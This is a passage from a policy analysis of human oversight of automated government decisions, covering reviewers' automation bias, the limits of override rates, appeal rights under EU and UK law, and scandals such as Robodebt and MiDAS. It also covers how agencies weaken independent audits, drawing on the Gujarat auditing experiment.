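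Training might help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the other group.

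Those percentages include trials where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and performance in practice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training made the difference, but say they can't prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, and a statistical adjustment may not fully account for that.

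### Reviewers who ignore the model

Officials sometimes ignore models, which is a problem alongside automation bias. In Douglas County, Colorado, child welfare teams meet to decide whether reports of abuse or neglect need an investigation. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen some teams to see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Those teams looked at the score after discussing each report. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

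Teams took little notice of middling scores. When an extreme score conflicted with their own judgment, they usually explained it away, for example by saying the tool put too much weight on a family's past. They dropped one report with a score of 19 because they thought the tool did not account for details of the parents' behavior. The researchers never saw anyone question a score that matched the team's judgment.

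The teams may not have been wrong to do this, because they had information about the report in front of them, such as a new injury or a recent divorce, and the tool had none. But some of their reasons were mistaken. They expected the score to reflect parents' criminal records, which the tool didn't use.

A much larger study found slightly more influence. In a county in the western United States, screening teams could see a similar score in the morning but, because of a technical limitation, not in the afternoon. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, compared mornings with afternoons, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. Access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to take up low-risk reports, and more likely to choose a less intrusive assessment for those they did take up. The effects didn't extend to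 higher-risk reports, and they faded over time. The estimates are rough, because morning and afternoon cases differed in some ways and the researchers lacked exact session times from before the launch.

Reviewers should sometimes ignore a score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) examined the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool had shown staff some incorrect scores. Green acknowledges that an evaluation of the tool found that staff overrode many of its errors. This is some of the best evidence for human sign-off because it comes from real mistakes in real cases.

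In the food stamp experiment, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly, though they could have got them all right by copying its answers. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "underreliance plateau", meaning that users stop improving as the chatbot approaches perfect accuracy.

Reviewers follow bad advice and ignore good advice when they can't tell the two apart. Having information of their own probably matters most. The Colorado teams could weigh the score against a detailed report from a teacher or a nurse, while the Los Angeles caseworkers had only their memory of the rules. An official who sees only the model's summary is in a worse position than either group.

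If a chatbot is right at least 96 per cent of the time and a person using it is right 76 per cent of the time, the person is making the results worse. That is a strong argument for removing the reviewer when the question is narrow and has a known answer. It is weaker where officials have facts that the model lacks, or where the decision depends on how to weigh one person's interests against another's. Removing reviewers would also remove the people who might refuse an unlawful order, which they can do even if they are less accurate than the model.

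### Why counting overrides isn't enough

Agencies and suppliers often point to overrides as proof that people are still in charge. In Allegheny County, social workers disagreed with the hotline tool's risk scores about a third of the time, according to AP. Under European data protection guidance, regulators may regard a system's decisions as fully automated if officials almost never disagree with it.

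We can learn little from an override rate unless we know which recommendations the reviewer rejected. Here are three ways to handle the same 400 recommendations, 16 of which are wrong.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Bad recommendations stopped | Good recommendations rejected | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3% | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Confused | 3% | 1 | 11 | 26 |
| Signs everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 16 |

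The careful and confused reviewers have the same override rate, but the careful one prevents most of the errors and the confused one does more harm than the person who signs everything. We should also expect a low rate if the model is good. If only one of the 400 recommendations were wrong, a perfect reviewer would override 0.25 per cent of them and would be hard to distinguish from someone who read none. Setting a minimum override rate would be worse still, because a reviewer could meet it by rejecting cases at random.

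It is more informative to plant errors and see who finds them. Airports do something similar when software adds the image of a fake weapon to an X-ray of a real bag, to check whether the screener notices. In a government office, it could work like this:

1. Someone outside the reviewer's team writes wrong recommendations that resemble the model's real mistakes.
2. The office slips them into the reviewer's queue and makes sure that none can take effect.
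3. It counts how many she catches, and has a specialist check a sample of her other overrides to see how many were justified.

If the office planted two errors a day, it would have 100 results after 50 working days. If the reviewer caught 30 of the errors, her true catch rate would probably be between 21 and 39 per cent. With only 20 planted errors, the range would be more than twice as wide, so a brief exercise would give only a rough estimate.

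The office can then estimate how many real errors it is missing. If the reviewer stops about five a day and catches 30 per cent, there are probably about 16 in total, and 11 are getting through.

Planted errors may be more obvious than real ones, and reviewers who expect them may pay more attention than usual, so the true catch rate could be lower than the measured one. Nobody can plant a type of mistake that they haven't thought of. The results could also be used to punish staff for an impossible workload. Even so, a minister would learn much more from them than from an override rate. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they adopt a system.

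### How the signer takes the blame

Police in Detroit once arrested the wrong man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. Green recounts that representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but police leaders chose to give detectives such a system.

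The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the detective's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who chose it.

Human sign-off makes it easy for an agency to shift blame, because it puts a reviewer's name on the decision. The reviewer with 72 seconds per case didn't choose the model, the caseload or the information on her screen. But if one of her 11 daily mistakes becomes a scandal, the agency can truthfully say that a trained official approved it. Agencies can also describe the same system differently when it suits them. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limitations.

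Attention to Lavender's reviewers may have missed a more important decision, which was how much error commanders would accept. Kahn and colleagues say that early reports of operators having only seconds to judge each target were probably wrong. They think the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had accepted under its rules of engagement. If so, even diligent analysts were working within a tolerance for error that their commanders had set.

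A signer who had plenty of time and a clear warning in the file still has no excuse for approving a bad decision. But her share of the blame should depend on how much control she had. To judge that, investigators need to know who set the caseload, who chose the cut-off and what the agency knew about the error rate. An agency could record all of this before anything goes wrong.

### What might make sign-off work

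One remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's advice. Green lists this among the more promising ideas and cites experiments in which it improved results. It forces reviewers to look at the evidence and gives them an answer of their own to compare with the model's. The Colorado teams worked this way and didn't defer to the tool, though they also got little use out of it. The remedy doesn't always work, because participants in the West Point study also committed to an answer first, and some still abandoned a correct one.

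The bigger drawback is that a caseworker who has to read the whole asylum interview and reach a view before opening the summary will save little or none of the 23 minutes the summary was supposed to save. Few departments are therefore likely to do this for every case, but they could do it for a random sample, which would also show how often people and the model disagree when neither has influenced the other.

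Caseload limits give reviewers more time directly. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, one person can do 32 a day, and 400 cases need 13 reviewers instead of one. A government that bought the model to save money may not want to pay for the extra reviewers. It could instead give one reviewer the 32 riskiest cases. Suppose those contain 10 of the day's 16 errors. If she catches 80 per cent of the 10 because she has time to look, she stops eight errors, compared with about five when she skims all 400 cases.

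That depends on picking the right cases, and a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. If the office picked 32 cases at random, they would contain only one or two errors. Nobody would have looked at the other 368 cases, so they would be automated decisions in law as well as in practice. This may be an advantage, since the people affected would at least get the legal protections for automated decisions, which they might have lost if a reviewer had signed off each case after 72 seconds.

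More time helps reviewers only if they can easily check the model's output against its source. The Home Office's pilot summaries made this difficult because they had no references to the transcript. Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing caseworkers the exact passage of the rules that supports an answer, but they haven't yet tested whether this makes caseworkers more accurate. Explanations written by the system itself are riskier. Green cites studies in which such explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more.

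Finally, officials need protection when they override a model. The incentives often favour agreement, as in the Home Office's system for immigration cases, where officials have to give an explanation only if they reject the system's recommendation. One Colorado team worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision "because of the score". An official who overrides a model and turns out to be wrong has to explain the decision alone. If she had followed the model, she could have said that she relied on the approved tool.

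An agency could promise not to penalise staff who override the model in good faith, but they may not believe it until they see a colleague make a wrong override and still get a good appraisal. The agency should also tell staff when it expects them to override, as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study requested. The simplest change would be to ask officials for the same short explanation whether they accept or reject a recommendation, at least in a random sample of cases. Agreeing would then take as much effort as disagreeing, and a reviewer who couldn't explain why the model was right would have a reason to reread the file.

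## Appeals: whether affected people can challenge a decision and win

Even a reviewer who has to explain every approval will let some wrong decisions through, and the person affected then has to appeal. She has a big advantage over the reviewer because she knows the facts of her own life. Contestability is her practical ability to learn of the decision, challenge it and have it changed. It can be very low even in a country with generous rights of appeal, if few people manage to use them.

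### Where an appeal can fail

Suppose a council uses a model to rank applicants for public housing. The model puts a mother of two near the bottom because it counted her ex-husband's income as hers. Fully correcting this takes five steps, and each can fail.

1. She learns that a model played a part. If the letter says only that she is in band D, she may assume that a housing officer weighed her case, and it won't occur to her to ask what data the council used. British asylum claimants are in this position.
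2. She gets reasons. "Insufficient priority" gives her nothing to rebut. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who can't see why an algorithm decided against them can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision.
3. She files the appeal. She has to meet a deadline, fill in forms and perhaps pay a lawyer, at a time when she is looking for somewhere to live.
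4. She reaches somebody who can change the result. An internal reviewer may run the same model on the same data. A court may check only whether the council followed its own procedure.
5. The council corrects the fault for others. Her victory moves her up the list, but the model will go on counting ex-husbands' income until someone tells the people who maintain it.

Agencies neglected to learn from appeals long before they had AI. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI for Administrative Justice* (2024) points out that officials could learn from the data in appeals and complaints, yet agencies often repeat the same errors and leave tribunals to deal with them at much greater expense.

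### The right to reasons and to a human

European law mostly helps people get reasons for a decision and reach a human. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises. Public agencies mostly rely on the third. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human step in, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 leaves the details to the legislature.

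Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened this right. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could deny having decided anything, while the bank could say it didn't know how the score was calculated.

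In the second ruling, in February 2025, the court held that the GDPR contains a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Lawyers had disagreed about this for years, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court said Dun & Bradstreet must explain, in terms the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complicated formula isn't enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result may be. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

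That kind of explanation would be very useful to the housing applicant. If the council had to tell her that a household income £18,000 lower would put her in band B, she would probably recognise the £18,000 as her ex-husband's salary.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, even if a person makes the final choice. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article gives no new right to have the decision changed.

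Article 86 may also be of little use for now. It took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, because the amending law that postponed other parts did not postpone it. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are delayed until December 2027, along with Article 14. Until then, an agency can argue that no benefits or asylum system is legally high-risk and that nobody can therefore invoke Article 86 against it. The wait could be even longer for older systems, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make high-risk systems comply.

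It is also unclear how much Article 86 requires an agency to explain. A court in Sofia has asked the Court of Justice about this in two cases. In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), it asked whether a mobile phone customer may learn what data and parameters produced her bills. In the other, an expert witness used AI software to prepare a report. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* explains that if the expert must account for every calculation, courts can hardly use commercial software, because no supplier will disclose that much. Otherwise, people will get only as much explanation as the software licence allows.

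### When a human signature removes the right

Britain has replaced its version of Article 22 with rules that make automated decisions easier to adopt. The old rules banned such decisions with some exceptions, while the new ones permit them with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* has required an organisation that makes a significant decision by automated means alone to tell the person about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The human reviewer comes from the organisation that made the decision, so she may get a second review but not an independent one. The new rules don't cover decisions made before they took effect.

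The applicant loses all these rights if a reviewer's 72-second check counts as "meaningful human involvement", even though the ranking and the mistake are unchanged. She keeps any ordinary right of appeal and could ask a court to decide whether the council had inquired properly into the model's reliability, but both take longer than demanding that a human step in.

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from London's innovation office for local government, warns councils that human review must be more than a token gesture. The law gives an applicant little help in proving that the review of her case was only a token. The evidence that a reviewer spent 72 seconds on it, or hasn't rejected a ranking since March, is in the council's logs, where she can't easily get it. Without that evidence, she can't show that she has the right to contest the decision.

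Article 22D also lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that define which cases do or don't have meaningful human involvement. The regulations could require a minimum time per case, which would make Article 22C much stronger, but a minister under pressure to cut costs could instead declare that a quick check is enough.

The SCHUFA ruling offers EU residents a way around the problem. EU Law Radar observes that an official's signature on a decision proves very little if the test is whether the official draws strongly on the model's output. But SCHUFA was about a score that one company sold to another, and courts may rule differently when an agency runs its own model. The ruling also came after Brexit, so British courts can take it into account but needn't follow it.

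### How 4,600 errors survive

Appeals can correct few of an agency's errors even when most appeals succeed. In a hypothetical case, an agency makes 100,000 decisions and gets 5 per cent, or 5,000, wrong. If a tenth of the people wronged appeal and 80 per cent of those win, appeals correct 400 of the 5,000 errors.

| Stage | People wronged |
|---|---|
| Receive a wrong decision | 5,000 |
| Realise that something is wrong | 2,500 |
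| Get reasons they can use | 1,000 |
| Appeal in time | 500 |
| Win | 400 |

Suppose an agency wrongly decides 5,000 cases, 10 per cent of the people wronged appeal, and 80 per cent of those who appeal win. The agency corrects 400 errors and 4,600 stand. In general, the share of errors that appeals correct is the share of wronged people who appeal multiplied by the share of those who win, which here is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 per cent. A perfect tribunal would correct only 100 more errors, whereas doubling the number of wronged people who appeal would correct 400 more at the same success rate.

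The success rate of appeals is almost useless as a measure of the model's accuracy. The model is right in 95 per cent of cases, yet appellants win 80 per cent of the time, and a critic could conclude from this that the model is usually wrong. If 1,500 people with correct decisions also appealed and lost, the success rate would fall to 20 per cent, and the agency could boast about the lower rate even though the same 4,600 errors would still stand.

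Real figures from American health insurance are similar. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that the US government pays for to cover older and disabled people, and they often require doctors to get approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that the plans fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for approval in 2024. Patients or doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the denials, and the plans fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those. The plans therefore reversed about 380,000 denials, at least in part, and about 3.7 million remained unchanged.

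This is good evidence that challenging a denial can be worthwhile and that few people do it. It doesn't show that 80 per cent of the other denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and a plan may reverse a denial only because the doctor later sent a missing document.

KFF's figures also don't show whether AI makes denials worse, because they don't separate the requests that software helped to assess from the rest. In a 2023 lawsuit, patients' families alleged that an algorithm used by UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, had an error rate above 90 per cent. They based that number on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, which is the mistake the invented example illustrates. UnitedHealth says the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. A Senate subcommittee's 2024 report is more suggestive, though it doesn't prove that automation increased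 denials. It found that the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its review.

### Three scandals

In Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, governments wrongly demanded money from tens or hundreds of thousands of people who had some right to appeal. The software was mostly simple by today's standards, but a more accurate model wouldn't remove the reasons appeals failed.

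From 2015, Australia's welfare agency used a system known as Robodebt to compare the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If they couldn't explain a difference, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months with no income, the system would assume she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while unemployed and bill her for the benefits unless she could produce payslips that might be years old.

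When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million of this.

Some people appealed against debts raised by Robodebt and won, but the agency didn't correct the fault for anyone else. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The agency accepted its defeats in individual cases and kept using the method. It didn't appeal to a higher level of the tribunal, which would have published its ruling, so other people's lawyers had no precedent to cite. The scheme collapsed in November 2019, after legal aid lawyers took Deanna Amato's case to the Federal Court and the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. In 2023 a royal commission found that Robodebt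 was "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal".

In the **Dutch childcare benefits scandal**, the tax authority could demand a whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros, because a parent had not paid a small part of their own share of the childcare costs. The courts did not help the parents whose cases reached them. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no useful answer, and some later received files with many pages blacked out.

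The national ombudsman investigated the treatment of 232 families and in 2017 criticised it as disproportionately harsh. But the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. So a parent could get a hearing before independent judges and still lose, because the judges thought the law left them no choice. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 blamed the judges along with ministers, officials and parliament. A persistent lawyer, two MPs and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws exposed the scandal, and the government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

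**MiDAS.** Many people in Michigan never learned there was anything to appeal. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's MiDAS system checked unemployment claims for discrepancies and decided whether the claimant had committed fraud. It sent questions to online accounts that many people had stopped checking once they found work. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days could be found guilty of fraud by default, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed sum. Some people learned of the fraud finding only when the state took their tax refund, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

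A federal lawsuit in 2015 led the state to review the cases. The journalist Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings the system made alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of another 22,589 findings in which a person played some part. Human involvement may have reduced errors, although the two groups of cases probably differed in other ways. Even so, with 44 per cent of those findings wrong, it was a poor safeguard. In 2022 Michigan's highest court let victims seek damages, and the state agreed to pay US$20 million.

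Ordinary appeals didn't stop any of these schemes, though they may have stopped others too early for them to become famous scandals. A government that wants to continue a scheme can tolerate losing individual cases for years, because each loss cancels only one debt.

### Appeals that AI writes

AI has recently made it much easier to file an appeal. A chatbot can explain a refusal letter, find the relevant rule and draft the grounds in a few minutes, at almost no cost. For people who can't afford a lawyer, this may be the most useful thing AI has done to help them challenge decisions. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* contrasts that benefit with what it calls "AI clog", the growing number of complaints that British public bodies are struggling to answer.

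Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Australia's workplace tribunal estimates that its workload has grown 70 per cent in three years, partly because of AI (The Next Web, *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped...*). In Britain, claims to employment tribunals rose 39 per cent in a year (Scottish Legal News, *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*), and the backlog reached 64,000. Most of those cases are against private employers, but tribunals that hear claims against the state face similar pressures.

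Judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, is a more surprising example because it is harder and more expensive to start than a complaint. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) counts 2,630 applications in England and Wales in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 in all of 2025. If the second half matches the first, the 2026 total will be 44 per cent higher than the 2025 total. The judge in charge of the court suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file claims.

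This is only a suspicion, and caseloads rise and fall for many reasons. *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the employment judges call their own evidence about AI anecdotal. One employment lawyer told Scottish Legal News that the delays began well before generative AI and that the tribunals had lacked resources for years. A government that underfunds its tribunals or makes too many bad decisions also has a motive to blame chatbots.

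If chatbots had tripled the number of wronged people who appealed in the invented example, the agency would have corrected 1,200 errors instead of 400, provided the tribunal could hear every appeal. Suppose the tribunal can hear only 2,000 appeals a year, and it used to receive 500 from people with wrong decisions and 1,500 from people with correct ones. If both groups triple, it receives 6,000 appeals and still hears 2,000. If it hears the same mix as before, it still corrects only 400 errors a year, and the queue grows by 4,000 appeals a year.

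Long documents make this worse. *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a skeleton argument, which is supposed to be a brief outline, that was written with ChatGPT and ran to 300 pages. Invented evidence could do more lasting damage, because a tribunal that can't trust documents may start to disbelieve honest people. Britain's Upper Tribunal has warned of "an existential threat to the integrity of the immigration appeal system" (Rose, 2026, *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns*).

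Tribunals could track how many claims fail at the first stage to see whether AI is improving access or only adding weak claims. Guy and Tomlinson suggest this for judicial review, where a judge must give permission before a full hearing. If poor AI-written claims explain the increase in claims, judges should be refusing permission more often.

Tribunals may respond with AI of their own. The Administrative Justice Council, which advises on the British system, wants tribunal reform to turn to AI next (Legal Futures, *Introducing AI “should be next phase of tribunal reform”*). Immigration judges have already had training on a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot that can outline and summarise cases (Eastern Eye, *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*). The tool might help reduce a backlog of asylum appeals that nearly doubled in a year. But one AI could then summarise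 a claimant's interview for the caseworker and another could summarise her appeal for the judge. If both overlook the same detail, the appeal adds little protection. The usual statistics would not reveal this. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) describes a review which found that the justice system measures whether AI saves time but not whether it helps people.

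### Remedies that don't depend on each person appealing

Four reforms would make it easier to win, or would help people who never appeal.

**A burden of proof on the agency.** Robodebt depended on making people disprove their debts. If the agency had needed evidence of what somebody earned in each fortnight, it could not have raised most of the debts by averaging income. Agencies object that only the claimant knows some facts, such as who lives in her home. A reasonable rule would ask her for facts she can be expected to have, and make the agency prove that its method works and that its data are about the right person. The agency should also have to prove that its human review was meaningful, since it holds the logs.

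**Suspension during the appeal.** If 1,000 people appeal against debts of £1,000 each and 80 per cent of them will win, collecting at once takes £800,000 from people who owe nothing, while waiting only delays the £200,000 the state is owed. If just 20 per cent will win, waiting delays £800,000, but a delay usually harms the state much less than losing £1,000 harms a family on benefits. Suspending a decision to stop a benefit is more expensive, because the agency has to keep paying and may never get the money back, and some people will appeal just to gain time. The US Supreme Court nevertheless decided in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that officials must offer a hearing before they cut off welfare payments, because people in need can't wait for a later one.

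**Collective claims** are more suitable than they used to be because software can repeat the same error in many cases. When 1,000 officials make separate mistakes, a court may have to examine each one, but everyone whose debt was calculated by income averaging under Australia's Robodebt scheme had the same legal question. One case can answer it and spare the tribunal thousands of hearings. The drawbacks are delay and modest payments. The 2021 Robodebt settlement provided A$112 million on top of refunds, or less than A$300 for each person with an unlawful debt. In 2025, a decade after the scheme began, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

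**Automatic review of similar cases** would probably correct the most errors. Suppose 60 per cent of the 5,000 errors in the invented example come from one faulty rule, such as counting an ex-husband's income. When the first few appeals expose the rule, the agency searches its records for everyone the rule affected and corrects all 3,000 cases. With the 160 successful appeals about other faults, the total is 3,160, compared with 400 when each person has to appeal. The search may be quick because the agency has a record of the data the model used. Michigan's review shows that an agency can recheck tens of thousands of cases when it has to.

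Automatic review lets the agency decide which cases are similar, and the agency has an interest in defining similarity narrowly. After several rulings against its method in 2017, Australia's welfare agency chose to apply each one only to the case it decided. The duty to review would therefore need a fixed trigger, perhaps ten successful appeals on the same ground, and someone outside the agency with the power to enforce it. People who benefited from the mistake should be able to keep what they received, or they might have reason to hope that nobody appeals.

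None of this would let people appeal against the model's goal. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, notes that remedies for individuals usually begin after someone has set the target. In the fraud example with the aggressive cut-off, the benefits office accused 4,400 honest people. All of them could clear their names and receive an apology without anyone having to reconsider the cut-off.

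## Independent audits: who pays, who gets access and who checks the auditor

An audit examines the whole system instead of one person's case, so an auditor can question the cut-off itself and find mistakes that nobody appealed against. But unlike someone who appeals, an agency that commissions an audit may hope its mistakes don't come out.

### How an agency can weaken an audit

Suppose the benefits office hires a firm to audit its fraud model, and they agree that the audit will cover "the accuracy of the model". The firm will count wrong scores but won't ask who valued a false accusation at £200. That number helps to determine who gets accused, so an audit that leaves it out can't detect technocratic capture. An agency can also keep a whole system out of scope by not mentioning it. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes a review of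 New York City, which relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

The audit firm then needs access to the model, its settings, the case files and the staff who work with them. The office may instead offer a written description or a cleaned-up extract of the data that it prepared itself. The supplier may refuse to hand over anything it regards as a trade secret.

When the firm tests the model, even a fair sample can miss a serious fault. Suppose the model wrongly accuses 12 per cent of recently widowed claimants, who make 1 per cent of all claims. A random sample of 500 claims will include about five of theirs, and there is a 53 per cent chance that the model wrongly accused none of them. To find the fault, the auditors would have to deliberately sample a few hundred recently widowed claimants, which they can do only if they control the sample and already suspect a problem.

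The office will usually see a draft of the report. That is fair, since auditors make factual mistakes, but it also gives the office a chance to push for a finding to be downgraded from "serious" to "moderate", or for the report to be kept private. Finally, if no law makes the office fix or stop using a model that fails the audit, it can ignore the findings.

An auditor who resists these pressures may lose the client. In an invented example, the office will bring the firm £200,000 in future fees, and a damning report has a 50 per cent chance of losing them, so honesty costs the firm £100,000 on average. If the firm were caught softening its report, it would lose £1 million in other business, but the chance of that is only 2 per cent. Softening the report therefore costs £20,000 on average, which makes leniency the more profitable choice.

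If an independent team rechecked a fifth of the firm's work and caught every softened report it rechecked, softening a report would cost the firm £200,000 on average, and honest reporting would be more profitable. Alternatively, somebody other than the office could choose and pay the firm, so that it would lose little or no money by writing a damning report.

### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

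The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from a two-year field experiment on factory audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had needed an annual audit, and they hired and paid the auditors themselves.

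Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper one at a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. This happened despite rules that were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

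The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
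- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the chimneys and drains.

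| | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the legal limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as legal, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the rechecks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors reported many readings just below the limit, probably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very clean result.

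The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the main problem was what they gained by lying, rather than a shortage of honest firms. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. They had most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

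The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it can't show which one mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody rechecks the readings, a plant can still bribe a randomly assigned auditor. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with rechecks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring anything.

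A government could copy most of this for AI by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a levy on agencies or suppliers, and having a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. The repeat tests would work best for measures such as error rates, because the second team can run the same cases again. They would work less well for judgements, such as whether the training data suit the purpose, on which two honest auditors may disagree. There are also far fewer organisations that can audit an advanced AI model than the 42 audit firms Gujarat had to choose from in the first year.

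### What changed after Enron

The United States reformed financial auditing differently after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other services. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies and inspects, investigates and fines auditors.

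As Duflo and colleagues point out, the Act didn't fundamentally change auditors' incentives. Companies still choose and pay the firms that audit them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, wanted the law to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't agree. Such a rule might have made less difference than they hoped. Gujarat already limited audit firms to three years at a plant, and false reporting was still common there.

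The American reform therefore has rechecks like Gujarat's, but it does not assign auditors at random or pay them centrally. It has probably made auditors more careful, but a firm that upsets its client can still lose the account. Evidence from credit ratings suggests that this matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

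### New York's law on hiring software

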